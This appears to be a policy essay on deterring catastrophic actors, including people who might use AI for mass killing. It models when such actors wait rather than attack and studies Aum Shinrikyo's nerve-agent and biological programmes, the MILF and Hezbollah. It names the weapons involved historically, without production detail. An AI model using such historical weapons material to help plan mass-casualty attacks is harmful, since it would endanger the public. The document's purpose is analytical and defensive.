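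However, the actor must believe that a failed attempt would set the cause back. If *f* equals *w*, failure does the cause no harm, and any chance of success is a reason to try. The setback needed to deter the actor also grows with the chance of success. If *p* were 0.20 instead of 0.01, *f* would have to be below 0.125 to make the actor wait, a setback of more than 17 percentage points. Better security lowers *p*, so the actor gives up less by waiting and a smaller threatened setback is enough.

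A threat that falls short of the threshold achieves nothing. *Targeting by Transnational Terrorist Groups* (2010) found a similar threshold in a mathematical model of where terrorist groups choose to attack. The model represents deterrence by making it more attractive for a group to give up. Attacks declined only after the value of giving up passed a threshold, which was closer to the perceived value of attacking the United States than to that of attacking France. Plots that began inside rich countries declined last, because the plotters were already close to valuable targets. An employee who already had access to a powerful AI system might be hard to deter for the same reason.

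Real people do not calculate like this. Most models of terrorist decisions assume fully rational attackers with constant, ordered preferences. Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller's *In the Opponent's Shoes* aims to make that assumption more realistic. Nobody could tell whether an actor's estimate of *f* was 0.292 or 0.294, so a government would want its threat to go well past the threshold. An actor might also be impatient. If they valued a later victory only half as much as an immediate one, the threshold for *f* would fall from about 0.293 to about 0.283, and the government would have to threaten a somewhat larger setback.

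### The price of making the actor wait

In the example with *f* = 0.25, the actor waits because the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent with waiting and 25.75 percent with an attempt. If these estimates are correct, the government has persuaded the actor to choose the option that makes catastrophe more likely. This illustrates Schelling's point about opposed preferences. When two sides agree on the odds and care only about whether the catastrophe happens, whatever is better for one is worse for the other.

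A government might still want the actor to wait. A failed attempt could kill many people, and the government would care about those deaths even if the actor did not. The government could also use the time to reduce the danger. If it cut the chance of a later catastrophe from 30 percent to 5 percent, the delay would be well worth it.

The actor may also be too optimistic. Suppose it believes that *w* is 0.30 when it is already 0.05. This mistake protects everyone else, but it makes deterrence depend on a belief that the government would normally want to discourage. If the actor learned the truth while *p* was still 0.01, it would wait only if it also believed that *f* was below about 0.040. If *w* fell below 0.01, even the prospect of a failure that ended the cause completely would not deter it, because an immediate attempt would be more likely to succeed than waiting.

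Hopelessness can therefore either restrain such an actor or provoke it. An actor who thinks an attack today is hopeless may wait for a better day, while one who thinks the cause is losing may act before it is too late. Wilner cites research showing that some people expect to lose something by not acting. Schelling similarly warned about an enemy who reacts "like a trapped lion" when left with no tolerable alternative.

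This affects the policy that Sin describes as cumulative deterrence, in which a state defeats a group repeatedly until the group learns that it is unlikely to succeed. Each defeat may lower the group's estimate of *p*, but it may also lower *w*, so the order in which a government acts could matter. If the government announced that it would soon close every route to a dangerous AI system but left existing systems poorly guarded, it would give the actor a reason to hurry. If it first reduced the chance of a successful attempt to 1 in 10,000, even an actor who gave the cause only a 1 percent chance would have a reason to wait, provided that a failed attempt would reduce that chance by more than about a hundredth of a percentage point.

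### When a threat becomes an inducement

Some groups want their enemies to retaliate. The political scientists Kydd and Walter write that al-Qaeda hoped the September 11 attacks would provoke an American military response that would mobilize Muslims around the world. For a group with this plan, an attack that kills fewer people than intended may still help its cause if the response is violent enough. In the model, *f* would then be higher than *w*, and the threat of a large military response would make an attack more attractive.

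The historian Bernard Lewis applied a more extreme version of this reasoning to Iran. Lappin, in *Bernard Lewis: Iran in apocalyptic mood*, reports that Lewis told an audience in Jerusalem that President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad and his circle saw mutually assured destruction "as an incentive, not a deterrent". Lewis thought they expected a final struggle that their messianic figure would win. In a 2006 newspaper article, he also warned that August 22 of that year might be a suitable date for an attack on Israel, though he said it was far from certain that Ahmadinejad planned one. The day passed without an attack. His warning shows that a belief about the end of the world is an uncertain guide to someone's plans, since a person can expect a final war without wanting to start it.

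Suppose, though, that an actor would accept annihilation by any route. A government threatens to answer an attempt with a military strike, and the actor thinks the strike would have a 10 percent chance of starting a war that killed everyone. If *f* was 0.25 before the threat, it is now 0.25 + 0.10 × 0.75 = 0.325. The total for an attempt rises from 0.2575 to about 0.332, which is more than the 0.30 the actor expects from waiting, so the threat causes an actor who would have waited to attack. Even an attempt that was certain to fail would now seem worth making, because the military response might kill everyone.

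The same threat could deter a successionist. A nuclear war that destroyed chip factories, power stations and data centers would probably end any hope of a successor, so it would lower *f*. A government that did not know which kind of person it faced could make matters worse by threatening escalation.

An essay on Oxford University Press's blog (2012) partly answers Lewis. It distinguishes a "crazy" state, which is wholly unpredictable, from an irrational one, which it argues can be deterred. Iran's leaders might someday welcome an apocalypse more than they feared military destruction, the essay argues, but other threats could still influence them. For a group that wants annihilation by any route, those threats would have to damage its project without adding to the destruction. Arresting members after a failed attempt, seizing the group's computers or exposing its suppliers could do this.

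## Aum Shinrikyo: what it sought, when it paused and why police did not stop it

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious movement whose leader predicted the end of the world and eventually tried to bring it about. On March 20, 1995, its members released the nerve agent sarin on five Tokyo subway trains. They had spent much of the previous five years trying to make weapons that could kill on a huge scale. ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing, survivors and victims' families still seeking closure* reports that Aum killed 27 people in all its attacks. Police came close to the group several times before the subway attack, mostly without knowing how close, and former members have since described how the group reacted.

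### From saving the world to attacking it

Shoko Asahara, a partially sighted acupuncturist from southern Japan, started the group in 1984 as a yoga and meditation circle with fifteen followers, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*. He renamed it Aum Shinrikyo in 1987 and began to warn of nuclear war, which he at first said Aum could prevent. The judgment that sentenced him to death, published by the Courts of Japan, quotes a sermon from July 1987 in which he said that nuclear weapons would become pointless once Aum had produced 30,000 enlightened people. In a book published the following month, he wrote that nuclear war was certain between 1999 and 2003 unless Aum had at least two branches in every country by 1993.

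By 1989 Asahara had stopped promising to prevent the war. In May that year he wrote that Armageddon was unavoidable, but that Aum could limit the deaths to a quarter of the world's population if it produced enough enlightened people. He had already told lay followers that the survivors would be people who kept Buddhist precepts, lived in self-denial and were devoted to the god Shiva or to their guru. He added that nobody in the world practised this as intensely as Aum's members.

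The last change came in 1990. Asahara and 24 senior members ran for parliament that February. All of them lost badly, and he claimed that the count was fraudulent. In about April he called more than twenty senior followers to his room and told them that the election had been a test, and that it had shown Aum's gentler teachings could not save the world. He ordered them to spread botulinum bacteria, which produce an extremely potent poison, across the globe. He said this was properly a job for the gods, but they would be unable to spare the people who ought to remain, so Aum would do it instead and leave "the children of Aum" alive.

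In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek describes the same progression, from averting the apocalypse to surviving it to hastening it. He considers the election defeat the apparent trigger for the last step. The defeat may only have sped up a change already under way. Bleek also reports that Asahara asked his disciples in 1989 to name the most potent poison, and according to the judgment, members were trying to grow the bacteria by about March 1990, before the speech.

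Asahara justified killing with a doctrine called *poa*. In Tibetan Buddhism, the word refers to helping the spirit of a dead person towards a better rebirth. Asahara extended it to the living, teaching that if someone was going to accumulate bad karma and fall into hell, a spiritual master could help them by having them killed first. The World Religions and Spirituality Project traces this version to a murder in February 1989, but the judgment quotes a sermon from January 1987 in which he already used the word for killing on a guru's orders. In the same sermon, he recommended that most people take the safer path of not killing. Aum taught that everyone living in the material world was accumulating bad karma, so the doctrine could cover almost anybody outside the group.

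Aum was therefore willing to kill most of humanity, but it did not want everyone dead. Its members expected to inherit what was left, and in June 1994 they set up a shadow government of 22 ministries with Asahara as "sacred ruler". Aum also cared about its position in the existing world. It fought to register as a religious corporation, partly for the tax advantages, and started more than 60 lawsuits within 18 months of its recognition in 1989, according to an article by Schreiber (2026) on whether anyone could have prevented the subway attack. A group like this has a good deal to lose, so its behavior is weak evidence about a person who wants no survivors. It is better evidence about the more numerous violent groups that expect to survive.

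### Murders to protect the movement

Aum's first killings had little to do with the apocalypse. In September 1988 a lay follower, Terayuki Majima, began behaving strangely during training. Senior members doused him with water on Asahara's instructions, and he died. Asahara decided not to tell the police, because he thought the publicity would halt Aum's work of salvation, and had the body burned. Shuji Taguchi, a member who had helped burn it, later wanted to leave and threatened to kill Asahara. Five members took part in murdering Taguchi in February 1989.

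The lawyer Tsutsumi Sakamoto represented parents whose children had cut off contact after joining Aum. On November 4, 1989, six members broke into his home in Yokohama and killed him, his wife and their one-year-old son. The court found that Asahara ordered the murder because Sakamoto's work threatened the movement's growth and its coming election campaign.

Asahara's motives in 1989 were ordinary ones for a crime. He was protecting his organization and his own standing in it. He also went to some trouble to avoid getting caught, which suggests that he cared what the police might do.

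### The weapons and their victims

By March 1995 Aum had about 11,400 members in Japan and branches in four other countries, according to the Public Security Intelligence Agency's *オウム真理教とは* ("What Is Aum Shinrikyo?"). About 1,100 of them had renounced ordinary life and lived in its communes. Bleek cites a US Senate subcommittee's estimate that the group's resources exceeded $1 billion. About a dozen people in the inner circle committed most of the crimes. Others staffed the weapons plants, many of them probably without knowing what the plants were for.

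Asahara said there was no choice but to dump 70 tons of sarin on Tokyo. Aum built a plant to mass-produce the sarin and bought a Soviet-made military helicopter to spread it. Members also visited an archive in Serbia to look for information on earthquake machines. The table gives the main programmes and their results, as Bleek, the court and the intelligence agency report them.

| Programme | Period | Result |
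|---|---|---|
| Botulinum toxin | 1990, and again in 1993 | Several releases in and around Tokyo, with no known victims |
| Phosgene, a poison gas | 1990–91 | Plant never finished |
| Anthrax | 1993 | Several releases in and around Tokyo, which caused a foul smell but no known human illness |
| Nuclear weapons | 1993 | Members looked for uranium in Australia and did not find enough |
| "Plasma weapon" | 1992–93 | Never completed |
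| Sarin | 1993–95 | Mass killings in Matsumoto and Tokyo |
| VX, another nerve agent | 1994–95 | One murder and two attempted murders |

On June 27, 1994, Aum members released sarin near a dormitory for judges in Matsumoto, a city in central Japan. Three judges living there were about to rule on a land dispute involving the group. The attack killed eight people and injured about 140, by the count used in the criminal trials. One judge went to hospital, and the court postponed its ruling indefinitely, which was the attack's immediate purpose.

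The subway attack killed 13 people, and a fourteenth victim died in March 2020 after 25 years of illness. By 2010, officials had recognized more than 5,800 others as injured.

### The pause that began in 1990

In late October and November 1990, police arrested several senior members over Aum's purchase of land in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, and searched its premises around the country. They were investigating breaches of land-use law and knew nothing about Aum's weapons work, including the chemical weapons plant it was building on the land.

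A key member of Aum told researchers that the group's leaders took the arrests as a sign of an imminent raid and dismantled their chemical and biological facilities. They revived the work in 1992. This account comes mainly from a 2011 study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his colleagues interviewed imprisoned Aum members for the study, including some on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the project, summarizes the study.

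According to the judgment, the pause began less abruptly. The phosgene project moved to Kumamoto at about the time of the arrests and petered out only around August 1991. From then until the autumn of 1992, Asahara did not talk about killing people with biological or chemical weapons. In November 1992 he told members of his science team that they were starting again. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's account suggests even less of a pause. It describes Aum building secret laboratories from 1991 onwards and sending members to Congo in October 1992 to look for the Ebola virus. Aum clearly cut back after the arrests, but it may never have stopped completely.

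This is the closest thing to deterrence in Aum's history. Fear of discovery led the group to give up facilities that it had paid for and wanted, but nobody intended that effect. The police did not know Aum had weapons, so they had not forbidden any weapons work or offered to leave the group alone if it gave the weapons up.

Dismantling the plants was also the obvious way to hide them. But if Aum had only wanted to hide the evidence, it could have started again once the police had finished with the land case. The long gap suggests that the scare had some lasting effect, though there are other explanations. The first biological attacks had failed, and Asahara had become absorbed in touring abroad, appearing on television and recruiting. Bleek attributes the revival in 1992 to Asahara's whims rather than to any outside event, so his whims may also have prolonged the pause.

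Whatever caused it, the pause did not weaken Aum. Asahara met officials in Russia and opened a branch in Moscow. His science team built an airship and some robots to impress science students, and a graduate researcher in organic chemistry was among those who joined. In February 1993 members used their Russian contacts to study weapons and brought home most of the parts of an assault rifle. This fits the pattern of temporary deterrence. The authorities gained time but did not use it because they did not know Aum had paused.

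### Failure without consequences

Aum failed repeatedly before it killed anyone with an unconventional weapon. In 1990 its trucks sprayed liquid near two US naval bases, the main international airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities did not notice. In 1993 Aum tried anthrax, then botulinum again, and both failed. Bleek thinks the group most likely never obtained dangerous strains.

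After its biological weapons repeatedly failed, Aum put its effort into chemical weapons rather than losing hope and giving up. According to one former leader, Asahara decided that Americans had exaggerated the danger of biological weapons to trick groups like his into wasting their time. In Sin's terms, Aum dropped a tactic and kept the strategy. Its own incompetence caused the change, and no one had set out to stop it, so the episode is weak evidence about deterrence by denial.

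A botched release cost Aum some money but had no other consequences, so Aum had no reason to save its efforts for a better occasion. In the model of waiting, *f* was almost as high as *w*, so Aum could keep trying however poor the odds.

Bleek adds that the absence of consequences emboldened the group. Someone had left an Aum badge in the Sakamotos' home and a follower tipped off the police, but police made no arrests for the murders until 1995. In the summer of 1993, Aum sprayed anthrax from the roof of its building in a residential part of Tokyo, and neighbors complained about the smell. Police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. After the Matsumoto attack, members attacked three people with VX in the five weeks beginning December 2, 1994, killing one.

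Each unpunished crime gave Aum's leaders reason to think they were less likely to be caught. The crimes also made it harder for members to stop. People who had helped with a murder could not easily leave, and the men who had killed a family already risked a death sentence, so another murder would have added little to the punishment they faced. Bleek suggests that a firm response to the early crimes might have made the later ones less likely. This is plausible, though Aum's growing skill would have produced some of the same escalation, since it had no sarin to use in 1990.

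### The newspaper report of January 1, 1995

On New Year's Day 1995 the Yomiuri Shimbun, a national newspaper, reported on its front page that soil near an Aum facility in Kamikuishiki contained traces of sarin. Aum had its largest commune and its sarin plant in Kamikuishiki, a village near Mount Fuji in Yamanashi Prefecture.

Asahara immediately ordered Tomomasa Nakagawa, a doctor in the inner circle, to get rid of everything connected with sarin, according to a chapter published by Japan's Cabinet Office. Nakagawa later recalled that he did not sleep for the first three days. Aum destroyed about 20 liters of sarin, along with its VX and other illegal chemicals, and stopped all construction at the plant. Until about the end of February, it worked on disguising the building as a place of worship, with a large image of Shiva hiding the equipment.

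Public exposure thus accomplished more in a few days than the police had in six months. But Aum was acting to conceal its activities, and its violence continued. On January 4, three days after the article appeared, members attacked the head of the association of Aum's victims with VX and nearly killed him. Aum also failed to destroy all its ingredients for sarin, and used some of what remained to make the sarin it released in the subway.

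The effect was still valuable, because Aum was frightened enough to destroy most of its weapons rather than hide them for later use. It lost its stockpile and its factory, and it attacked in March with what it could produce from the remains.

### An attack to stop a raid

By the middle of March, Aum had good reason to expect a police raid. On February 28 its members had abducted Kiyoshi Kariya, a Tokyo notary's office manager whose sister had belonged to Aum, and he died while they held him. On March 16 a weekly magazine quoted an unnamed security official who said police were preparing a major raid, probably by early May. On March 18, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project, Asahara learned that a raid was likely and ordered the sarin for an attack on Tokyo.

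Two days later, five members released sarin on three subway lines that run through Kasumigaseki station, which serves the government district and police headquarters. The intelligence agency says the purpose was to disrupt the investigation. The World Religions and Spirituality Project thinks it less likely that Asahara meant the attack as the first act of his cosmic war. The choice of station and the timing both favor the agency's explanation.

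This is the clearest case of provocation among the episodes, although the police did not intend to provoke Aum. They were not trying to deter it either. They planned to search its buildings whatever it did that week, so Aum had nothing to gain by staying quiet. Its leaders expected to lose their weapons, their freedom and the movement itself within days, and they still had some sarin. Their position was much like that of Schelling's trapped lion. The attack was meant to prevent the search, but police raided Aum's premises on March 22.

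Attacks continued for a time after the arrests began. Fujita (2018), in *オウム大量処刑にはたらいた国家意志* ("The Will of the State in the Mass Execution of Aum"), notes that members who were still free tried to release cyanide gas at Tokyo's Shinjuku station during the spring holidays. On May 16, the day police arrested Asahara, a parcel bomb sent to the Tokyo metropolitan government seriously injured one person.

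### How the police fell behind

Takashi Kakimi headed the National Police Agency's Criminal Affairs Bureau from September 1993 and was the most senior official overseeing the investigation. He said almost nothing about it in public until his eighties, when he gave a series of interviews and, in 2025, published a book based on the agency's records. The Nippon.com review of the book, titled *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, and the Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to 'go on the offensive'* (2025) together give a fairly complete account. Kakimi was partly defending his own record, but most of what he disclosed is unflattering to him.

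He took the job almost four years after the Sakamotos disappeared. At that time, he told The Japan Times (2025), the police did not recognize Aum as a dangerous organization.

After the Matsumoto attack, the police first suspected the wrong man. A public laboratory in Nagano identified sarin in pond water the next day but, as Japan's Cabinet Office recounts, the analyst could not believe the result and sent the sample to a national institute for a second opinion. The authorities announced the finding a week after the attack. By then the Nagano police suspected Yoshiyuki Kono, the resident who had first reported the gas, because he kept an unusual collection of chemicals at home. The press treated him as a suspect too. Kono was a victim of the attack, and the Nagano police did not formally apologize to him until the summer of 2002, according to *The Sentencing of Asahara*.

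Meanwhile, some officers were following better leads. By early August 1994 police knew that one of the casualties was a judge hearing a case about Aum, and that a company linked to Aum had bought chemicals suitable for making sarin. Police in Kanagawa, the prefecture where the Sakamotos had lived, found a mention of sarin in an Aum newsletter printed before the Matsumoto attack. Kakimi says this was when his agency understood how dangerous the group was.

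At the end of September the Kanagawa police passed on a complaint about fumes that had killed plants near the Kamikuishiki facility. Kakimi's agency ordered soil samples on October 7, and a detective collected some while pretending to be a hiker picking wild vegetables. On November 16 the agency's laboratory confirmed that the soil contained residue from sarin.

The police now had a suspect, a motive, a record of purchases and physical evidence, but they took another four months to raid Aum. Several obstacles delayed them, and some were better reasons for waiting than others.

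One was that Japan had no law against making or possessing sarin, so the soil test did not by itself prove a crime. Investigators needed another offense to justify a search. On November 25 the bureau drew up a plan to begin within two to three months with the case of a former nurse whom Aum had confined in Yamanashi, followed by the case of an innkeeper from the southern prefecture of Miyazaki. The plan called for 600 investigators. On December 15 Kakimi discussed the plan for an hour with the head of the agency and other senior officials, and they decided that a search would be premature.

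Jurisdiction also held the police back. Each prefecture in Japan has its own police force, which investigates crimes in its own area, and only the Nagano, Yamanashi and Kanagawa forces had the authority to investigate Aum. The national agency wanted to involve the much larger Tokyo force, with its experienced detectives, but there was no known Aum case in the capital. A senior Tokyo detective quoted by Fujita recalled looking into Aum secretly because he had no right to do it openly. The lack of a known Tokyo case was partly the police's own doing, because Aum had sprayed anthrax over a Tokyo neighborhood in 1993 and the samples had not been tested.

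The police also worried about their officers, because they expected to find sarin in the plant and had little protective equipment. The worry was justified, since Aum still had 20 liters of sarin in December 1994. The Tokyo police did not receive their first 64 protective suits until March 18, 1995, almost nine months after the Matsumoto attack. Yet when the authorities asked the army for help, its chemical school prepared 400 sets of masks and suits and trained 400 riot police in about half a day, on March 19. The police could presumably have had such equipment and training months earlier if senior officials had decided to go ahead.

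Aum's religious status made investigators and journalists more cautious. Yukihiko Inoue, who led the Tokyo police in 1995, said that investigations of religious groups were taboo at the time. Tatsuo Kainaka, a prosecutor who directed the Aum cases, said that both investigators and journalists had noticed suspicious things but feared being accused of religious persecution. Their restraint had a sound principle behind it, since Japan's constitution protects religious freedom, but the police had received complaints of murder, kidnapping and confinement, which are crimes whatever the suspect believes.

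Kariya was abducted in Tokyo on February 28, which removed the territorial obstacle. Four days earlier, Kakimi's bureau had decided to act in early March with about 3,000 investigators. The Tokyo force now joined, but it wanted to search the buildings in the capital quickly, while the national agency wanted to search those and Kamikuishiki at the same time. On March 17 they more or less settled on March 22, but when they met again on March 19 they still could not agree on the arrangements. Kakimi planned to fix the date on March 20.

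Kakimi reveals in his book that six of Aum's followers were serving in the Tokyo police. The book's reviewer concludes that one of them may have warned the group of the raid, but nobody has shown that this happened. Aum could have worked out from the newspapers and the Kariya case that a raid was coming. Even the army instructors who trained the riot police on March 19 guessed the purpose of the training. A leak would more easily explain why Aum acted in March, since the magazine had predicted only that a raid would come by early May.

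### Could anyone have foreseen it?

A police officer who had worked on the case told a tabloid reporter, who later wrote the Nippon.com review, that nobody could have foreseen or prevented the subway attack. Kakimi made a more modest claim, telling The Japan Times, "We didn't expect an attack."

The officer's view has some merit. No private group had killed people with a chemical weapon before Aum did, and a later head of the Tokyo police, who was serving in Osaka in 1995, told an interviewer that officers then worried about bombs and guns and did not see chemical weapons as a realistic threat. Police almost certainly could not have predicted the date and place of the attack, because Asahara chose them only days in advance.

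The claim is much harder to accept for the months after Matsumoto. Someone in Japan had just used sarin to kill eight people, and from November 16 the police had strong evidence of who it was. In a short memoir, *警視庁警備第二課装備係警部補（事件当時） 神 正三さんの手記*, a former equipment officer in the Tokyo police recalls that after Matsumoto senior officers told his section to prepare for a similar attack in Tokyo, which led to the 64 suits. In January 1995 the American weapons specialist Kyle Olson warned in a Japanese magazine that the Tokyo subway was vulnerable to poison gas, and predicted that the culprits would choose a larger target next time. Residents of Kamikuishiki, families of members and the lawyers searching for the Sakamotos had complained to the authorities about Aum for years.

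To prevent the attack, police needed to search a building where they already believed there was sarin, which they could have done without predicting the attack. Kakimi now accepts this. He says they could have searched before finishing their investigation, and he regrets the "indecision".

A raid in November or December would have been risky, because Aum had a stock of nerve agent and might have used all of it if it had learned of the plan. The safest time was probably January or February, when Aum had destroyed most of its chemicals and was busy covering up the plant. The police could not have known that a raid had become safer, and they spent those weeks gathering evidence for the confinement cases.

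## Threatening the cause, the legacy and the survival of the group

In January 1995 Aum destroyed most of its nerve agent because a newspaper story had put the movement in danger. Its leader was ready to see most of humanity die, but he did not want to lose Aum. Other people who care little about prison or death may still care about their cause's prospects, their group's survival, a leader's position in it, or how others will remember the act. A government can threaten any of these, but each threat works only on someone with certain beliefs.

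### What the actor has to believe

A threat to the cause works on people who think that the cause has a future without an attack, that an attack could ruin that future, and that the government will leave the cause alone if they don't attack. Trager and Zagorcheva add that the government must be able to take back whatever it offers. Releasing captured militants usually gives it no leverage over a highly motivated group, because such a group was never afraid of capture. Peace talks are more useful because the government can break them off. A government can also damage a cause without finding the people behind it, for example by restricting their fundraising or helping their opponents.

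Threatening the group's existence can deter its members only if they love the group for its own sake or think the cause needs it, and only if they believe the government could break it up. The National Academies' *Discouraging Terrorism*, a study written after the September 11 attacks, suggests that al-Qaeda might have waited if it had expected the attacks to leave it crippled and scattered. This is speculation, since nobody outside al-Qaeda observed the decision.

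A government facing several groups may be unable to fight them all, which makes its threats less believable. Trager and Zagorcheva suggest that it promise to concentrate on whichever group is most dangerous. Each group then has a reason to be a little less violent than the others, and since none can trust the rest to hold back, all become more cautious. This would do little to restrain a group that planned one final act and did not expect to need protection afterwards.

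Davis and Jenkins found that terrorist leaders care deeply about control and know that their power depends on whether they seem to be winning. A leader might cancel a risky plan if he thought failure would make him look foolish or help a rival, but only if he also thought he could cancel it without losing face. A leader who has promised his followers that the world will end this year may find an attack less embarrassing than letting the year pass uneventfully.

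A threat to someone's legacy works only if the person cares what some audience will think and expects that audience to survive. After a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019, New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, refused to say his name because he had wanted notoriety. Such a policy might discourage a later attacker who wanted fame. Someone who expects to kill everyone expects no audience, so the threat would work only if they worried about failing and being remembered for poisoning a few strangers. A successionist might imagine the machines as the audience, and governments can't control what machines will admire. There is much less evidence for threats to a legacy than for threats to a cause or a group.

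### The Moro Islamic Liberation Front

The Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF) spent decades fighting for self-rule for Muslims in the southern Philippines. In the 1990s it let foreign militants train at its main base, including members of Jemaah Islamiyah, the Southeast Asian network that carried out the 2002 Bali bombing. The Philippine army captured the base in 2000, but the MILF kept fighting. Trager and Zagorcheva take this as a sign that its members were highly motivated.

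After September 11, the American and Philippine governments threatened resources the MILF needed for its cause. They warned that the United States might list the group as a terrorist organization, which would make it harder for the MILF to raise money abroad. The American ambassador said the MILF's area would lose $30 million in aid if the group kept its links to Jemaah Islamiyah. In May 2003, according to International Crisis Group's *Southern Philippines Backgrounder* (2004), President Gloria Macapagal-Arroyo gave the MILF until June 1 to renounce all terrorist ties or risk being listed.

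American troops were also helping the Philippine army fight Abu Sayyaf, a smaller group known for kidnappings and bombings. The operation killed several hundred of the group's members in 2002, but most of its leaders survived and the violence moved to another island. The MILF could see that the United States was able to hurt it badly, and the American and Philippine governments could see that force alone might not defeat the MILF, so both sides had a reason to prefer a deal. The MILF could expect talks on self-rule, aid for its region and less American involvement in its war.

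In November 2002 the MILF promised to help arrest about 100 suspected members of al-Qaeda and Jemaah Islamiyah. Stronger evidence of a change came in 2005, when a joint body for sharing intelligence finally began work. International Crisis Group's *The Philippines* (2008) reports that the government gave the MILF a list of 53 wanted people that April, including 32 foreign militants. About two months later, according to a well-placed source, the MILF's chairman, Al-Haj Murad, ordered Abu Sayyaf's leader to leave its territory within 72 hours. After the deadline, the MILF told the government exactly where he was. Soldiers arrived six hours late, but the pursuit eventually drove him to the island of Jolo, where marines killed him in 2006.

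Trager and Zagorcheva consider this unusually good evidence for deterrence. A group that does nothing may never have wanted to act, but the MILF had already worked with al-Qaeda and Jemaah Islamiyah, so it would presumably have done so again. Attacks by other groups also sharply increased the pressure on it.

However, much of the evidence available in 2005 consisted of promises. A year after Arroyo's ultimatum, International Crisis Group found that the MILF still had operational and training links with Jemaah Islamiyah. It could not tell whether the leaders were unaware of the links, preferred not to ask, or wanted to keep terrorism as an option while they negotiated. In 2008, about a dozen foreign militants were probably still living under MILF protection. The arrangement seems to have required them to lie low while the peace talks had a chance of success.

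The Jamestown Foundation's *MILF's Stalled Peace Process and Its Impact on Terrorism in Southeast Asia* points out that the MILF was not punished for sheltering such people. The Philippine government had repeatedly asked the United States not to list the group as a terrorist organization, because it feared wrecking the peace talks. The government wanted the talks to succeed too, so its threat to end them was hard to believe.

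The MILF may also have changed course for other reasons. Its founder, Salamat Hashim, died in July 2003, and many of its foreign ties had depended on his friendships. The group had always cared most about self-rule, so it may have wanted to get rid of foreign guests who drew soldiers into its territory. But the timing suggests that the offer mattered. The MILF cooperated most when negotiations were making progress, and *The Philippines* concludes that the group needed to see political benefits to keep cooperating. The intelligence-sharing arrangement lapsed in June 2007. Three weeks later, marines looking for a kidnapped priest clashed with MILF fighters, and ten marines were beheaded.

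The two sides signed a peace agreement in 2014. International Crisis Group (2022) reported that former MILF rebels were running an interim regional government and, with the army's help, had largely contained militants opposed to the peace. In September 2026, two rival camps from the MILF led the region's first parliamentary election with 35.2 and 32.4 percent of the vote, according to The Straits Times' *Coalition likely in Philippines' Muslim south with no clear winner in election* (2026). Their leaders could now lose public office as well as their cause.

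### Israel and Hezbollah

Israel and Hezbollah reached a narrower bargain while still at war. In the 1990s Hezbollah was fighting to drive Israeli forces out of southern Lebanon. Israel bombarded the area for a week in July 1993, killing about 120 Lebanese civilians and displacing about 300,000 people, according to the Human Rights Watch report *Civilian Pawns* (Hiltermann, Zard and colleagues, 1996). Hezbollah rockets killed two civilians in Israel.

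The United States then brokered an unwritten understanding that each side would leave the other's civilians alone unless the other side attacked civilians first. They could go on fighting each other's forces in the strip that Israel occupied. Hiltermann and colleagues counted at least thirty attacks on civilian areas over the next three years, so the understanding often failed. They also argue that it turned civilians into hostages, because each side treated the other's violations as permission to kill civilians.

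In April 1996 Israel tried to break Hezbollah with a larger bombardment. About 400,000 Lebanese fled, and 102 civilians died while sheltering in a United Nations compound. Hundreds of rockets still landed in northern Israel. Trager and Zagorcheva therefore conclude that brute force failed, but they think the operation put pressure on Hezbollah in other ways. The refugees created a crisis for the Lebanese government, which could pressure Hezbollah itself or ask Syria to do so. Hezbollah also risked losing the support of the people it lived among, which it needed to continue its war.

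In the Los Angeles Times' *Israel's Mission*, Israel's intelligence chief described the bargain he wanted as "Hezbollah doesn't fire, neither do we." In the agreement that followed, Hezbollah promised not to attack targets inside Israel, while Israel and its Lebanese allies promised not to attack Lebanese civilians. Hezbollah could still fight Israeli soldiers in southern Lebanon, which was its main purpose.

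The limits generally held for several years. In February 2000, however, Israel announced new rules that broke significantly with the 1996 agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israel, Hezbollah Both Lay Claim to Victory*. Israel left southern Lebanon that May. In July 2006, a few months after Trager and Zagorcheva's article appeared, a Hezbollah raid across the border led to a month of war.

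Israel's threats were only one source of restraint. Syria dominated Lebanon at the time and had its own reasons to keep the conflict limited. *New Rules of the Game*, a study from the Israeli institute INSS, attributes Hezbollah's caution after the withdrawal to a balance of Syrian, Iranian, Lebanese and Israeli influences. Hezbollah's rockets also deterred Israel, so the agreement was partly a case of an armed group deterring a state.

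Other governments should not copy Israel's method, which worked largely by making civilians suffer. International law forbids reprisals against civilians. The useful lesson is that a group willing to lose fighters may still try to protect its ability to fight. But Hezbollah and the MILF both wanted to govern or defend a population, so others could offer them something that a person who wants that population dead would not value.

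### What a committed successionist could lose

A researcher who is convinced that AI will replace humanity, and that this will be good, might consider using an AI system to kill so many people that machines take over sooner. The successionists quoted earlier have proposed nothing like this, but the hypothetical case is useful because the researcher's cause depends on computers, electricity and other people's research.

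If the attack failed, governments would still be in charge and badly frightened. They could shut down large data centers, restrict chip sales, seize model weights and ban the research a successor would need. A partial success could be just as bad for the researcher if it wrecked the chip factories and power stations. Someone who expects AI to replace humanity anyway would be risking these setbacks to make it happen a few years sooner. In the model of waiting, *w* is high for this person, and a crackdown would lower *f*.

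The threat can deter the researcher only if they believe the crackdown would be worldwide and lasting. The response to the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident gives some reason to doubt that it would be. Germany shut eight reactors within months and later closed the rest, but China paused approvals of new plants and then went back to building them. If the researcher expected one large country to keep training frontier models after an AI attack, they might expect only a short delay. Governments could make the threat more convincing by agreeing in advance on what they would all stop after a deliberate attack. They would also have to leave lawful research alone in the meantime.

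An automatic crackdown would punish thousands of developers who had done nothing wrong, and it might encourage people who hate AI to carry out attacks themselves. Someone with Ted Kaczynski's aims could stage an attack, blame successionists and let governments destroy the technology. To avoid rewarding this, governments would need to find out who was responsible before deciding how to respond, even though that would make the threat less certain.

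A successionist might also have more personal reasons to hold back. Someone who wants a *worthy* successor may not want its history to begin with a botched mass murder, and people who share that hope might disown whoever tried it. These reasons would probably matter more to someone who goes to meetings and writes essays than to someone who has already cut off former friends.

### Where these threats fail

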